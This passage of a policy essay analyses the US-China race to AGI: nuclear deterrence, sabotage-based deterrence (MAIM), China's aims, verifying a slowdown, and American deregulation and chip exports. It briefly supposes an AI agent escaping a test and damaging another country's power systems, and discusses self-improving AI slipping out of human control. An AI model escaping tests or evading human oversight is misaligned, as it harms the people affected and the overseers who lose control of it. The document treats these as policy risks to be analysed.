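A race could also make nuclear war more likely before anyone builds superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues worry that faster weapons will leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and that a weaker state might let AI decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system already automated part of that decision. They acknowledge that AI might also reduce the danger by helping to monitor treaties or making fewer emotional mistakes than people. But governments would need time to find out which systems they could trust.

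Winning the race may be worth less than advocates expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. An army with level-30 AI might easily defeat one with level-15 AI, but not one with level-29 AI, so being first would matter much less than being far ahead.

A large lead is hard to keep. If each improvement costs more than the last, the leader has to spend heavily to advance while others catch up cheaply. They can train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal its weights. In 2025, observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five can stop a determined effort by a powerful state.

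Advocates can plausibly answer that AI may discover ways to train better AI with the same chips, which would let the leader keep pulling ahead, and that it may also help protect the leader's computers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that either could happen. But the faster AI improves itself, the harder it is for people to remain in control, and a country gains no decisive advantage from a system it doesn't control.

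Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose the race. If China is not yet racing, an American programme could provoke it to start, and so lead to the Chinese victory the programme was meant to prevent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer agreements to test for safety and limit development, backed by inspections and penalties for cheating. When they add the benefits of cooperation to their payoff table, mutual restraint rises in value from 3 to 5 while racing alone stays at 3, so the contest becomes an assurance game. This result depends on the two governments being able to reach such agreements, and advocates of racing doubt that they can.

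Some cooperation requires less trust. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States could share alignment methods for the same reason, even without a treaty.

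### Would AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Aschenbrenner disagrees with Katzke and Futerman about racing, but they all consider a world in which superintelligence defeats nuclear weapons. In another chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that it would.

Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the United States' population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of disaster. Even a much richer and better-armed country may lose the auction if it cares less about what is at stake.

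AI could change this only by enabling a strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons, or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks the rival could counter most such plans. It could disconnect its control systems from outside networks to stop AI from breaking into them. If AI could find its submarines and mobile launchers, the rival could build decoys and move the real weapons at random. Even if AI could shoot down every missile, the rival could smuggle bombs into the other country's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

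A disarming strike would have to be almost perfectly reliable against each target. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that it must destroy 300 targets and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 300 is only about 5 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per target it is 74 per cent, and at 99.99 per cent it is 97 per cent. Better AI might make strikes this reliable, but nobody could rehearse the whole attack against a real enemy, so a president would have to risk American cities on an untested estimate.

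The usual objection is that we can't predict what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare trying to predict this to gorillas discussing how humans might defeat them, and point out that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. But he argues that if we assume AI could have any power that physics permits, racing no longer makes sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

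This is a strong reply to advocates but a weaker one to people who fear losing control of AI. Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI itself could become a threat.

A rival country could also need years to build decoys and move its weapons, and the leader in the AGI race might strike before then if it moved fast enough. But the leader would face delays too, because even a brilliantly designed weapon has to be manufactured, and troops have to be trained to use it. Fearon expects other countries to take countermeasures in the meantime, and he acknowledges that the resulting arms race would also be dangerous.

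His argument also allows for smaller advantages. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. Americans would therefore have good reason to worry about falling behind in military AI. But they could respond by dispersing and protecting their forces in the Pacific, which is much less drastic than racing to superintelligence.

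Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. The United States and China share an interest in preventing this, and an American victory over China in the race to AGI would do little to help.

### What would the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern supposes that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China, and that China's leaders then realise their mistake and begin their own crash programme. Gwern asks advocates to say exactly what the United States should do before China catches up.

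All the possible answers are uncomfortable. The United States could try to wreck Chinese AI projects with cyberattacks, or persuade the United Nations to ban them and enforce the ban with air strikes, but either could lead to war. It could license its technology to China and give up its lead. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid economic growth, after which both countries would have AGI. Gwern does not accept "ask the AGI" as a plan, because the AGI may recommend only things the government is unwilling to do.

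The mathematician John von Neumann had a plan of this kind in the early Cold War. He favoured bombing Moscow at once, which might have preserved American nuclear supremacy, but the United States was never going to do it.

Aschenbrenner proposed negotiating from strength, and Amodei has proposed that a coalition of democracies do something similar. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, and would then either accept American terms or be weak enough for the United States to disarm it with tolerable losses. Mateusz points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet could not impose the governments it wanted.

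Advocates could give Gwern a more modest answer: the United States needs only to avoid being dominated, and it could use its year ahead to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks, biological weapons and missiles. That answer is sensible, but a country that wants only to protect itself might be just as safe in a close second place. If so, the advocates' case for accepting great danger to come first is much weaker.

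### How a losing rival might respond

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that countries could prevent a race by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine under which nuclear powers hold back because they expect retaliation.

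Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would work. If one country made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting the project's software. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The threat alone might deter a government from starting. MAIM differs from a race because the countries slow each other down instead of speeding up.

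Whether a rival would carry out the threat depends on how it judges the risks of attacking and of not attacking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China values its present position at 1 and both American domination and a major war at 0. If an attack on American data centres has a 60 per cent chance of preserving China's position and a 40 per cent chance of starting a major war, attacking is worth 0.6. China then does better by attacking if it thinks the American project is more than 40 per cent likely to lead to domination. If half of the attacks that avoid war fail to stop the project, this threshold rises to 57 per cent.

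Chinese leaders who agreed with Fearon would put the chance of domination near zero and would not attack the data centres. If they agreed with Aschenbrenner, they might put it well above 57 per cent. American advocates give China more reason to attack the more persuasively they argue that winning means dominance.

Critics doubt that sabotage would work for long. A well-defended project might use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses, which could leave missiles as the only credible threat. Bombing would also leave the knowledge of how to build AI intact. As training methods become more efficient and chips improve, developers may be able to train dangerous systems without large data centres, or spread the work across many small ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM might delay superintelligence but probably couldn't prevent it permanently.

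Nuclear powers might also be unwilling to take the risk. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over activity that looks harmless, and a data centre training superintelligence may look much like one running a commercial chatbot. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. A government might take such a risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

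The uncertainty is dangerous because deterrence works only if both sides understand the threat in the same way. If American leaders think China is bluffing when it isn't, they may continue until China attacks. China might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believes that a forbidden project is inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach no firm conclusion on MAIM. It could provide time for safety research and negotiation. It also carries a risk of nuclear war, but so does an open race, and they can't say which risk is greater.

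In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, considers how the United States might discourage an attack. It could protect its data centres and keep spare ones, but this would be expensive and would slow its progress. It could threaten to retaliate, but it might not know who was responsible for a subtle act of sabotage. Threatening to destroy Chinese data centres might not deter China either, since a country losing the race would gladly give up its own weaker AI projects to destroy the leader's.

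The United States could also make an attack seem less necessary by sharing some of its technology with China, or even by deliberately leaving its data centres vulnerable. China could then wait without fear of losing its last chance to act. Mueller thinks such reassurance would be difficult while the United States was racing hard, because foreign governments pay more attention to what a country does than to what it promises.

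China may not want to stop the American project. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, obtain the results through espionage and then put them to better use. If so, an attack would destroy the research they hope to copy.

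## China: is it racing, and would it stop if the United States did?

If China's leaders would be content to copy American AI, as Mueller suggests, the contest is very different from the one American politicians describe. People worried about AI safety often tell the journalist Derek Thompson that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Many of them admit that they aren't experts on China, so for *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) asked a dozen people who are.

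The claim that China won't slow down raises three separate questions: whether the Chinese state wants AGI, whether Chinese companies want it, and whether either would hold back if the United States did. A government may care little about AGI while its companies pursue it, and may still reject a treaty that would keep the country in second place.

### What the Chinese state is aiming for

In the 2017 plan that alarmed Musk, China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its most comprehensive strategy today is the AI+ initiative, which is meant to spread AI through manufacturing, science and other industries. According to Transformer, neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in it, and its most urgent aims are to grow the economy and ease China's demographic problems. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, says in the Council on Foreign Relations'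 *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that the targets are for roughly 70 per cent of industry to use AI within four or five years and 90 per cent within nine or ten.

AGI appears in the five-year plan of March 2026, but the government committed only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a tool with many uses than a machine that overtakes humanity. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. James Lindsay, who interviewed Graylin, remarked that it is hard to say anybody won the electricity race.

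Official wording is weak evidence, since a government can leave its real aims out of its plans. Its use of chips is harder to hide. A state programme for AGI would need enormous computing power in a few places, and Transformer finds no concerted government effort to bring China's chips together. British intelligence reasoned similarly about the German bomb. But data centres, unlike a bomb factory, have other uses, so if Chinese leaders changed their minds, they could take over centres that companies had already built for ordinary business.

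Spending also suggests that China is not making an all-out effort. Private investors reportedly put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures exclude state funding and most of what large companies spend out of their own revenue, so they probably understate China's commitment. But even a high estimate of Chinese government funding, $56 billion for the year, would bring the Chinese total to only $68 billion, less than a quarter of the American private figure. Graylin roughly estimates spending at more than $1 trillion a year in the United States and $50 billion to $80 billion in China.

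China has less capital than the United States and can't freely buy the best American chips, so its low spending doesn't prove that its ambitions are modest. But a government that expected the first country with AGI to rule the world probably would have found more money, and probably wouldn't have discouraged its companies from buying the American chips that were available.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 article for The Wire China. They wrote that most of the Chinese leadership's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close and saw current methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough. Their article is not fully independent of Transformer's, which draws on research that its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Both articles also predate much of what Chinese companies said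 and did later in 2026.

### What Chinese companies are aiming for

Chinese companies sound much more like American ones. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (or Z.ai) and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 as evidence that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to that goal.

Specialists disagree about how typical Liang is. Graylin thinks one or two Chinese laboratories may share the American outlook but most do not. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics described himself to Thompson as "an outlier" for thinking Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe. He noted that Moonshot, another leading developer, also names AGI as a goal, and that other companies have told investors they are pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better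 AI systems with less and less human help.

Chinese developers talked openly about self-improving AI in 2026. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reports. Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026) reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie described it as a critical path to AGI but warned that it would make human oversight harder. In September, researchers from leading universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report with five stages that end with AI improving without human intervention (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026).

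People can publish such a plan without being able to carry it out, and a chief executive who is raising money has good reason to promise AGI. Altman had the same reason in 2017. "AGI" may also mean different things in the two countries. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, both think true AGI must have a body and learn from the physical world. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests that each country imagines the kind of AGI it is best placed to build. China has many robot suppliers but few advanced chips, while the United States has plenty of chips but is weaker in robotics. If Qian is right, American analysts who look only for giant data centres could miss a Chinese route to AGI through factories.

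The companies' finances are changing quickly. When Transformer compared Zhipu with OpenAI, Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion from private investors and its stock market listing, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. By October 2026, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). That is about as much as private investors put into all Chinese AI in 2025.

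The rival premise doesn't require a Chinese government plan, because companies are doing most of the work in the United States too. At least a few well-funded Chinese companies now want AGI. That is enough to support the weak reading of the premise, but not the strong reading that China will race whatever Americans do.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead vary widely. Graylin says that Chinese models score within 2 or 3 per cent of American ones on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and he puts one recent Chinese model a few months behind. A food delivery company trained that model on 50,000 chips made by the Chinese firm Huawei, which suggests that a Chinese developer can stay fairly close without American hardware or a national AGI programme. In September 2026, Trump put the lead at about a year, according to *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China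 Race* (Mills, 2026).

Both men were giving rough impressions. A small difference in test scores could still represent many months of work, and when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the test can no longer separate them. Public tests also leave out models that a company has built but not released. A model trained on a stronger model's answers may do well on familiar tests and worse on new kinds of work.

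The size of the lead determines how long the United States could slow down alone. Suppose it is six months ahead and halves its pace. If China continues at full speed, it will draw level after one year. If Chinese companies depend partly on copying American models, and therefore slow to three-quarters of their previous pace, catching up will take two years. With a one-year lead, both periods double.

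### Ó hÉigeartaigh's "dangerous fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the race to AGI is between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". Transformer quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling the race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks the story is false now but could become self-fulfilling.

If American officials insisted that they were racing for control of the world, they could create a security dilemma. Chinese officials who had treated AI as an industrial technology might come to see it as a matter of national survival. Chinese researchers who want stricter safety rules would then lose the argument at home, and Americans would cite the resulting Chinese programme as proof that they had been right to race.

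A little evidence supports the middle of this sequence. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. According to Graylin, American policy also strengthened a competitor, DeepSeek. Export controls forced it to make its models more efficient, and restrictions on Chinese students helped it recruit talented graduates who might otherwise have gone to the United States.

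One participant's remark doesn't show that American rhetoric changed Chinese policy, and China had its own ambitions before Americans began to talk about AGI in this way. Liang's desire for AGI, for example, hardly depends on American rhetoric. Ó hÉigeartaigh's denial that the Chinese state had a crash programme in 2025 is well supported. His prediction that American racing could produce one is plausible but not established.

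The main reply to him is that Chinese leaders can hide their intentions, or change them faster than foreigners notice. They debate their most important decisions in private. Graylin says the government neither knew nor cared about DeepSeek until late 2024 and early 2025, when the company's V3 and R1 models drew worldwide attention. Less than two years later, DeepSeek was raising one of the largest private investments in the history of AI.

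This reply is a good reason to keep watching China, but not to assume that it is already racing. American analysts made that kind of mistake about Soviet missiles. If the Chinese government wanted a decisive lead, it would probably pool scarce chips under its own control and stop companies from giving away their best models. Chinese developers still release many models for anyone to download. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba have started to keep some or all of theirs closed, but ByteDance at least seems to be doing so to make money.

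### Would China hold back?

The American government has never slowed AI development to see what China would do, so the evidence is indirect. Chinese developers must have their models certified before release, and Graylin says that regulators have checked more than 700. He uses this to reject the claim that China won't slow down if America does. But he also says that the rules have not slowed Chinese companies much. China's regulation therefore shows that a country can impose rules and remain competitive, but not that the Chinese government would accept slower progress.

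For several years, Chinese officials have also written about the risk of losing control of AI. They covered it in a national safety framework in 2024 and developed the point in 2025, according to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). In a later framework, they warned that AI development may speed itself up. The Communist Party also has a selfish reason to worry, because it doesn't tolerate rival centres of power and an AI that nobody could control might become one.

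In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion", or runaway improvement in AI, systems could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is good evidence that senior Party thinkers can discuss this danger openly, but weaker evidence about policy, because it doesn't call for a slowdown and some readers may take it as only the journal's own view.

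Other Chinese officials have been dismissive. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing described some of the American warnings of September 2026 as "fearmongering" and saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) describes a calmer version of the same position, in which Americans who fear that one of their own systems will escape are welcome to slow it down, but China does not intend to slow its progress on their account. Rapley thinks Beijing takes many of AI's dangers more seriously than Washington does. It worries about unemployment, cybercrime and political stability, and sees self-improving AI as a more distant problem for China because its models are behind.

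Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as "fast followers" that leave the hard work on alignment and security to the Americans and expect to build on it. If the Americans slowed down, the Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. But an agreement that froze both countries at their current levels would preserve the American lead, and China would have little reason to sign it unless it got something in return. Roussel and colleagues' model also predicts that a country well behind may race even when the leader holds back.

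China might find it easier to accept limits on superintelligence than on AGI. In an interview from the state newspaper *China Daily*, reprinted in the Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development*, an expert described AGI as a tool with broad prospects but thought superintelligence would be more like a living being, whose thoughts people might not understand or control. The headline was "Better slow than sorry", though *China Daily* did not endorse the view. An agreement that limited only superintelligence would let China pursue the economic benefits it wants most. But both governments would have to decide where AGI ends and superintelligence begins, and self-improving systems could pass from one to the other quickly.

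Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China is real, but he doubts that superintelligence would give either country a decisive strategic advantage. If both governments shared his doubt, each would have less to gain by cheating on an agreement and less to fear if the other cheated.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China held three rounds of talks at the highest level in 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

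The second round, Xi's state visit to Washington in September, had a small practical result. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

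An incident channel could be valuable in an emergency. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials might think the United States had attacked them. A quick explanation through the channel, with technical evidence, could prevent retaliation. But neither country has to slow its AI development to use the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Trump said that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*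 (2026), published on the Chinese government's website, was much more cautious. The table compares the two accounts.

| Subject | American officials | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guardrails | Trump said the two leaders had agreed on some | No mention |
| Military AI | Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in decisions | No mention |
| Superintelligence | Trump said they had discussed it | No mention |
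| AI safety in general | Trump presented the guardrails as a shared commitment | Xi said the countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

These accounts don't contradict each other, since Xi's call for coordination is compatible with guardrails and a short official summary may leave out much of a conversation. But Xinhua presents coordination as Xi's proposal, and none of the remarks it attributes to Trump concern AI. After the September visit, by contrast, both governments announced the incident channel. China would find it much easier to abandon guardrails that only the Americans have described.

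Even the American version contains few details. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding on military AI would work. If the two countries apply it to nuclear weapons, it could reduce the danger of a machine starting a war by mistake, but it would not limit how fast anyone builds AGI. Trump also told the summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Just before the meeting, his administration tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Chinese officials who suspect that American talk of safety is meant to hold China back could cite that timing as evidence.

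### What a mutual slowdown would have to verify

Even if Trump and Xi agreed to slow down, each could still fear that the other was cheating. To check compliance, they would first need to decide what to limit. The simplest choice is the amount of computing used to train a single model, because inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. Limiting what a model can do would address the danger more directly, but testing each other's best models would expose commercial and military secrets.

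The governments would then need to know where the chips are. American sales records would help locate American chips in China, but not the Huawei chips that Graylin describes, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories. China would want similar information about American chips. Inspectors would also have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one for customers, and both may happen on the same machines. Katzke and Futerman are fairly hopeful that inspectors could tell the difference. Vaynman and Volpe warn that civilian and military AI often look identical, which is a reason to expect this to be hard.

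Hidden sites would become more dangerous as training methods improved. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations for one model, a country with 10,000 hidden chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach it. If training methods became five times as efficient each year, then after two years the same site could produce an equally capable model in less than twelve days. The governments would therefore have to lower the limit regularly or find smaller and smaller sites.

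Counting chips would also miss some progress. A company could stay within the training limit while its existing models designed better algorithms for the next generation. Inspectors would need to see some of the research inside companies, and employees would need a safe way to report violations. Secrecy is a serious obstacle in China, where someone who exposes a state secret risks prison, but American companies also guard their methods closely.

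Verification could be imperfect as long as it revealed serious cheating before the other country had fallen too far behind to respond. If a hidden project needed a year to gain a dangerous lead and inspectors usually found such projects within three months, the honest country would have about nine months to resume its own work or put pressure on the cheater. As the earlier break-even example showed, a country that can detect cheating and rejoin the race may be better off accepting a slowdown even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat. Neither government has announced any inspections.

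## American policy: deregulation and chip sales in the name of the race

Even without an agreement, the United States can affect the race by deciding how strictly to regulate its AI companies and which chips they can buy or sell abroad. Someone who shared Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's fear that a Chinese victory would leave "no day after tomorrow" would refuse to sell China the computing power it needs to catch up, and would accept safety rules only if they barely reduced the American lead. The Trump administration has resisted most safety rules because of China, but it has also licensed the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies.

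### The China argument against safety rules

Technology companies used China as an argument against regulation before many people in Washington talked about AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would put the country behind its Chinese competitors, as Transformer recounts. Six years later, opponents of SB 1047 made the same argument against the Californian bill, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for dangers before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for the website stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

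California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the China argument worked.

The argument had more success in Washington. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

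In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration made "global dominance" its goal. It promised to remove regulatory barriers, build data centres faster, discourage states from regulating AI, and buy more AI for the government, especially the military. It also wanted other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards.

By September 2026, when several technology leaders called for slower development, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson were willing to talk about "guardrails". *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, relays their remarks from American news reports. Trump compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" who raised dangers that he said would not happen. Johnson said Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety, and that losing the American edge would be a "national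 security threat". Neither said how much of that edge he would give up for a guardrail. Bessent had gone further that spring, writing that the real threat to AI safety was another nation setting the global standard. On that view, almost any rule that slows American companies makes AI less safe.

AI companies have spent heavily to spread this argument. Meta funded the American Edge Project, which ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about the race with China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan and cited China in support of every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

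These companies would profit from looser rules whether or not China was racing, so their support for the argument is little evidence that it is true, though it isn't evidence against it either. Companies were also not the only ones paying for influence. Transformer discloses that its main funder, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, also supported think tanks that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's much tougher chip policy.

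### Does deregulation make a country safer?

The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Its clearest expression was a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House passed in May 2025 but which never became law. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether deregulation would deliver the security that its supporters promise. It would have to meet three conditions:

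- The lead it produces must last.
- Safety rules must slow innovation substantially.
- The extra speed must make the country safer overall.

Abiri thinks it fails all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up its safeguards may gain only a few months' advantage. Clear rules can also help companies by reducing uncertainty about what the law allows. And deregulation leaves a country exposed to its own products, first through cyberattacks and disinformation, later through help with biological weapons, and eventually through AGI that nobody can control.

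The evidence for the first claim supports Abiri less than it seems to. Test scores are a poor measure of how many months ahead American companies are, and if the lead is only a few months, a rule that delays them by that long could erase it. Advocates of racing can say that a short lead makes every month matter more. They would then have to explain what the United States could achieve in such a short time, which is the question Gwern asks them.

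Abiri acknowledges that the second claim rests largely on research into environmental regulation. One review of that research found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But a carmaker can still sell a cleaner car, while an AI company earns nothing from a model that a safety rule forbids it to release. The third claim is stronger, although American rules can't stop a terrorist from downloading a Chinese model. As long as American models are ahead, they will usually be the first to gain a dangerous ability, so regulating them would at least give everyone else time to prepare.

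### How much of the lead would safety rules cost?

In late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to put a number on the cost of safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* sets out the estimate, which has four steps:

1. The United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. Alexander considers this equivalent to a lead of one to two years.
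2. The main proposals at the time would have required the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results. They included California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.
3. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work, which is a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run.
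4. People at AI laboratories told Alexander that the full cost, including staff and delays, might be ten times higher, or 1 per cent. Later rules on outside audits and tracking chips might add another 1 per cent.

If training costs 2 per cent more, the same money buys about 2 per cent less training, and the American advantage falls from tenfold to about 9.8-fold (10 ÷ 1.02). If a tenfold advantage gives the United States a lead of one to two years, and the lead scales with the logarithm of the advantage, the lead shrinks by three to six days.

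One objection is that rules can delay companies as well as cost them money. If every model had to wait a month for outside testing, American companies would lose a month of their one- or two-year lead in released products, or 4 to 8 per cent of it. The loss would probably be smaller, since a company can train its next model while others test the last one, but it would still be much larger than Alexander's estimate.

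The estimate also covers only modest rules for the companies that train models. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess every year whether the AI they use discriminates. Alexander thinks laws of this kind could do more damage, because they might discourage thousands of small organisations from using AI. In his view, China hopes to make up for weaker models by using them more widely in factories, schools and weapons. He also assumes that safety campaigners want a pause only if China joins it. His figure doesn't apply if American companies slow down alone, since halving their pace would set them back by far more than 2 per cent.

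On the other hand, some safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased model weights, which should make the weights harder for China to steal. Devices that reveal a chip's location would help inspectors verify a future pause and also make smuggling easier to catch. Modest precautions now may also prevent a small accident that could cause a public panic and much harsher laws.

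Alexander mainly argues that other decisions matter much more. He cites an Institute for Progress projection that the United States would add 10 to 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026, depending on how much China smuggled. Selling China one of Nvidia's newest chip models, which the administration was then considering, would reduce the ratio to about 2. The table converts these figures into time and adds a case in which Alexander has badly underestimated the time lost.

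| Policy | American advantage in computing | Loss from a lead of one to two years |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules double training costs | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
| Sales of one of Nvidia's newest chips | 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The last row overstates the immediate effect because the projection covers only chips added in one year, and the United States would keep the chips it already had. The conversion is also rough, since better algorithms can partly replace chips. But even if the first row were wrong by a factor of thirty, the rules would set the United States back less than the sales would.

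### Slowing the rival instead of speeding up

Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to a rival. They appeal to people who want a lead but worry about moving too fast. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and controls slow China to three-quarters of its previous pace. After two years, the United States will be a year ahead, and its researchers will have had as much time as before to study each generation of AI. If the United States instead developed AI 25 per cent faster, it would gain the same lead, but its researchers would have a fifth less time for safety work on each generation.

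Chinese officials may see export controls as an attempt to hold their country down and respond by spending more on their own chips. The controls also depend on steady policy, since a customer can use chips for years after a brief period of sales.

American policy on chip exports has shifted. The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to block sales to China of the most advanced machines for printing chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and a much wider range of chipmaking equipment, partly because some officials expected AGI soon. It later tightened those restrictions, and in January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration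 announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Trump then reopened part of the Chinese market. After meeting Xi Jinping in late 2025, he said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind the Blackwell line. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for this for months. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has considered each export application separately. The chips pass through the United States on their way to China so the US government can collect a 25 per cent tariff.

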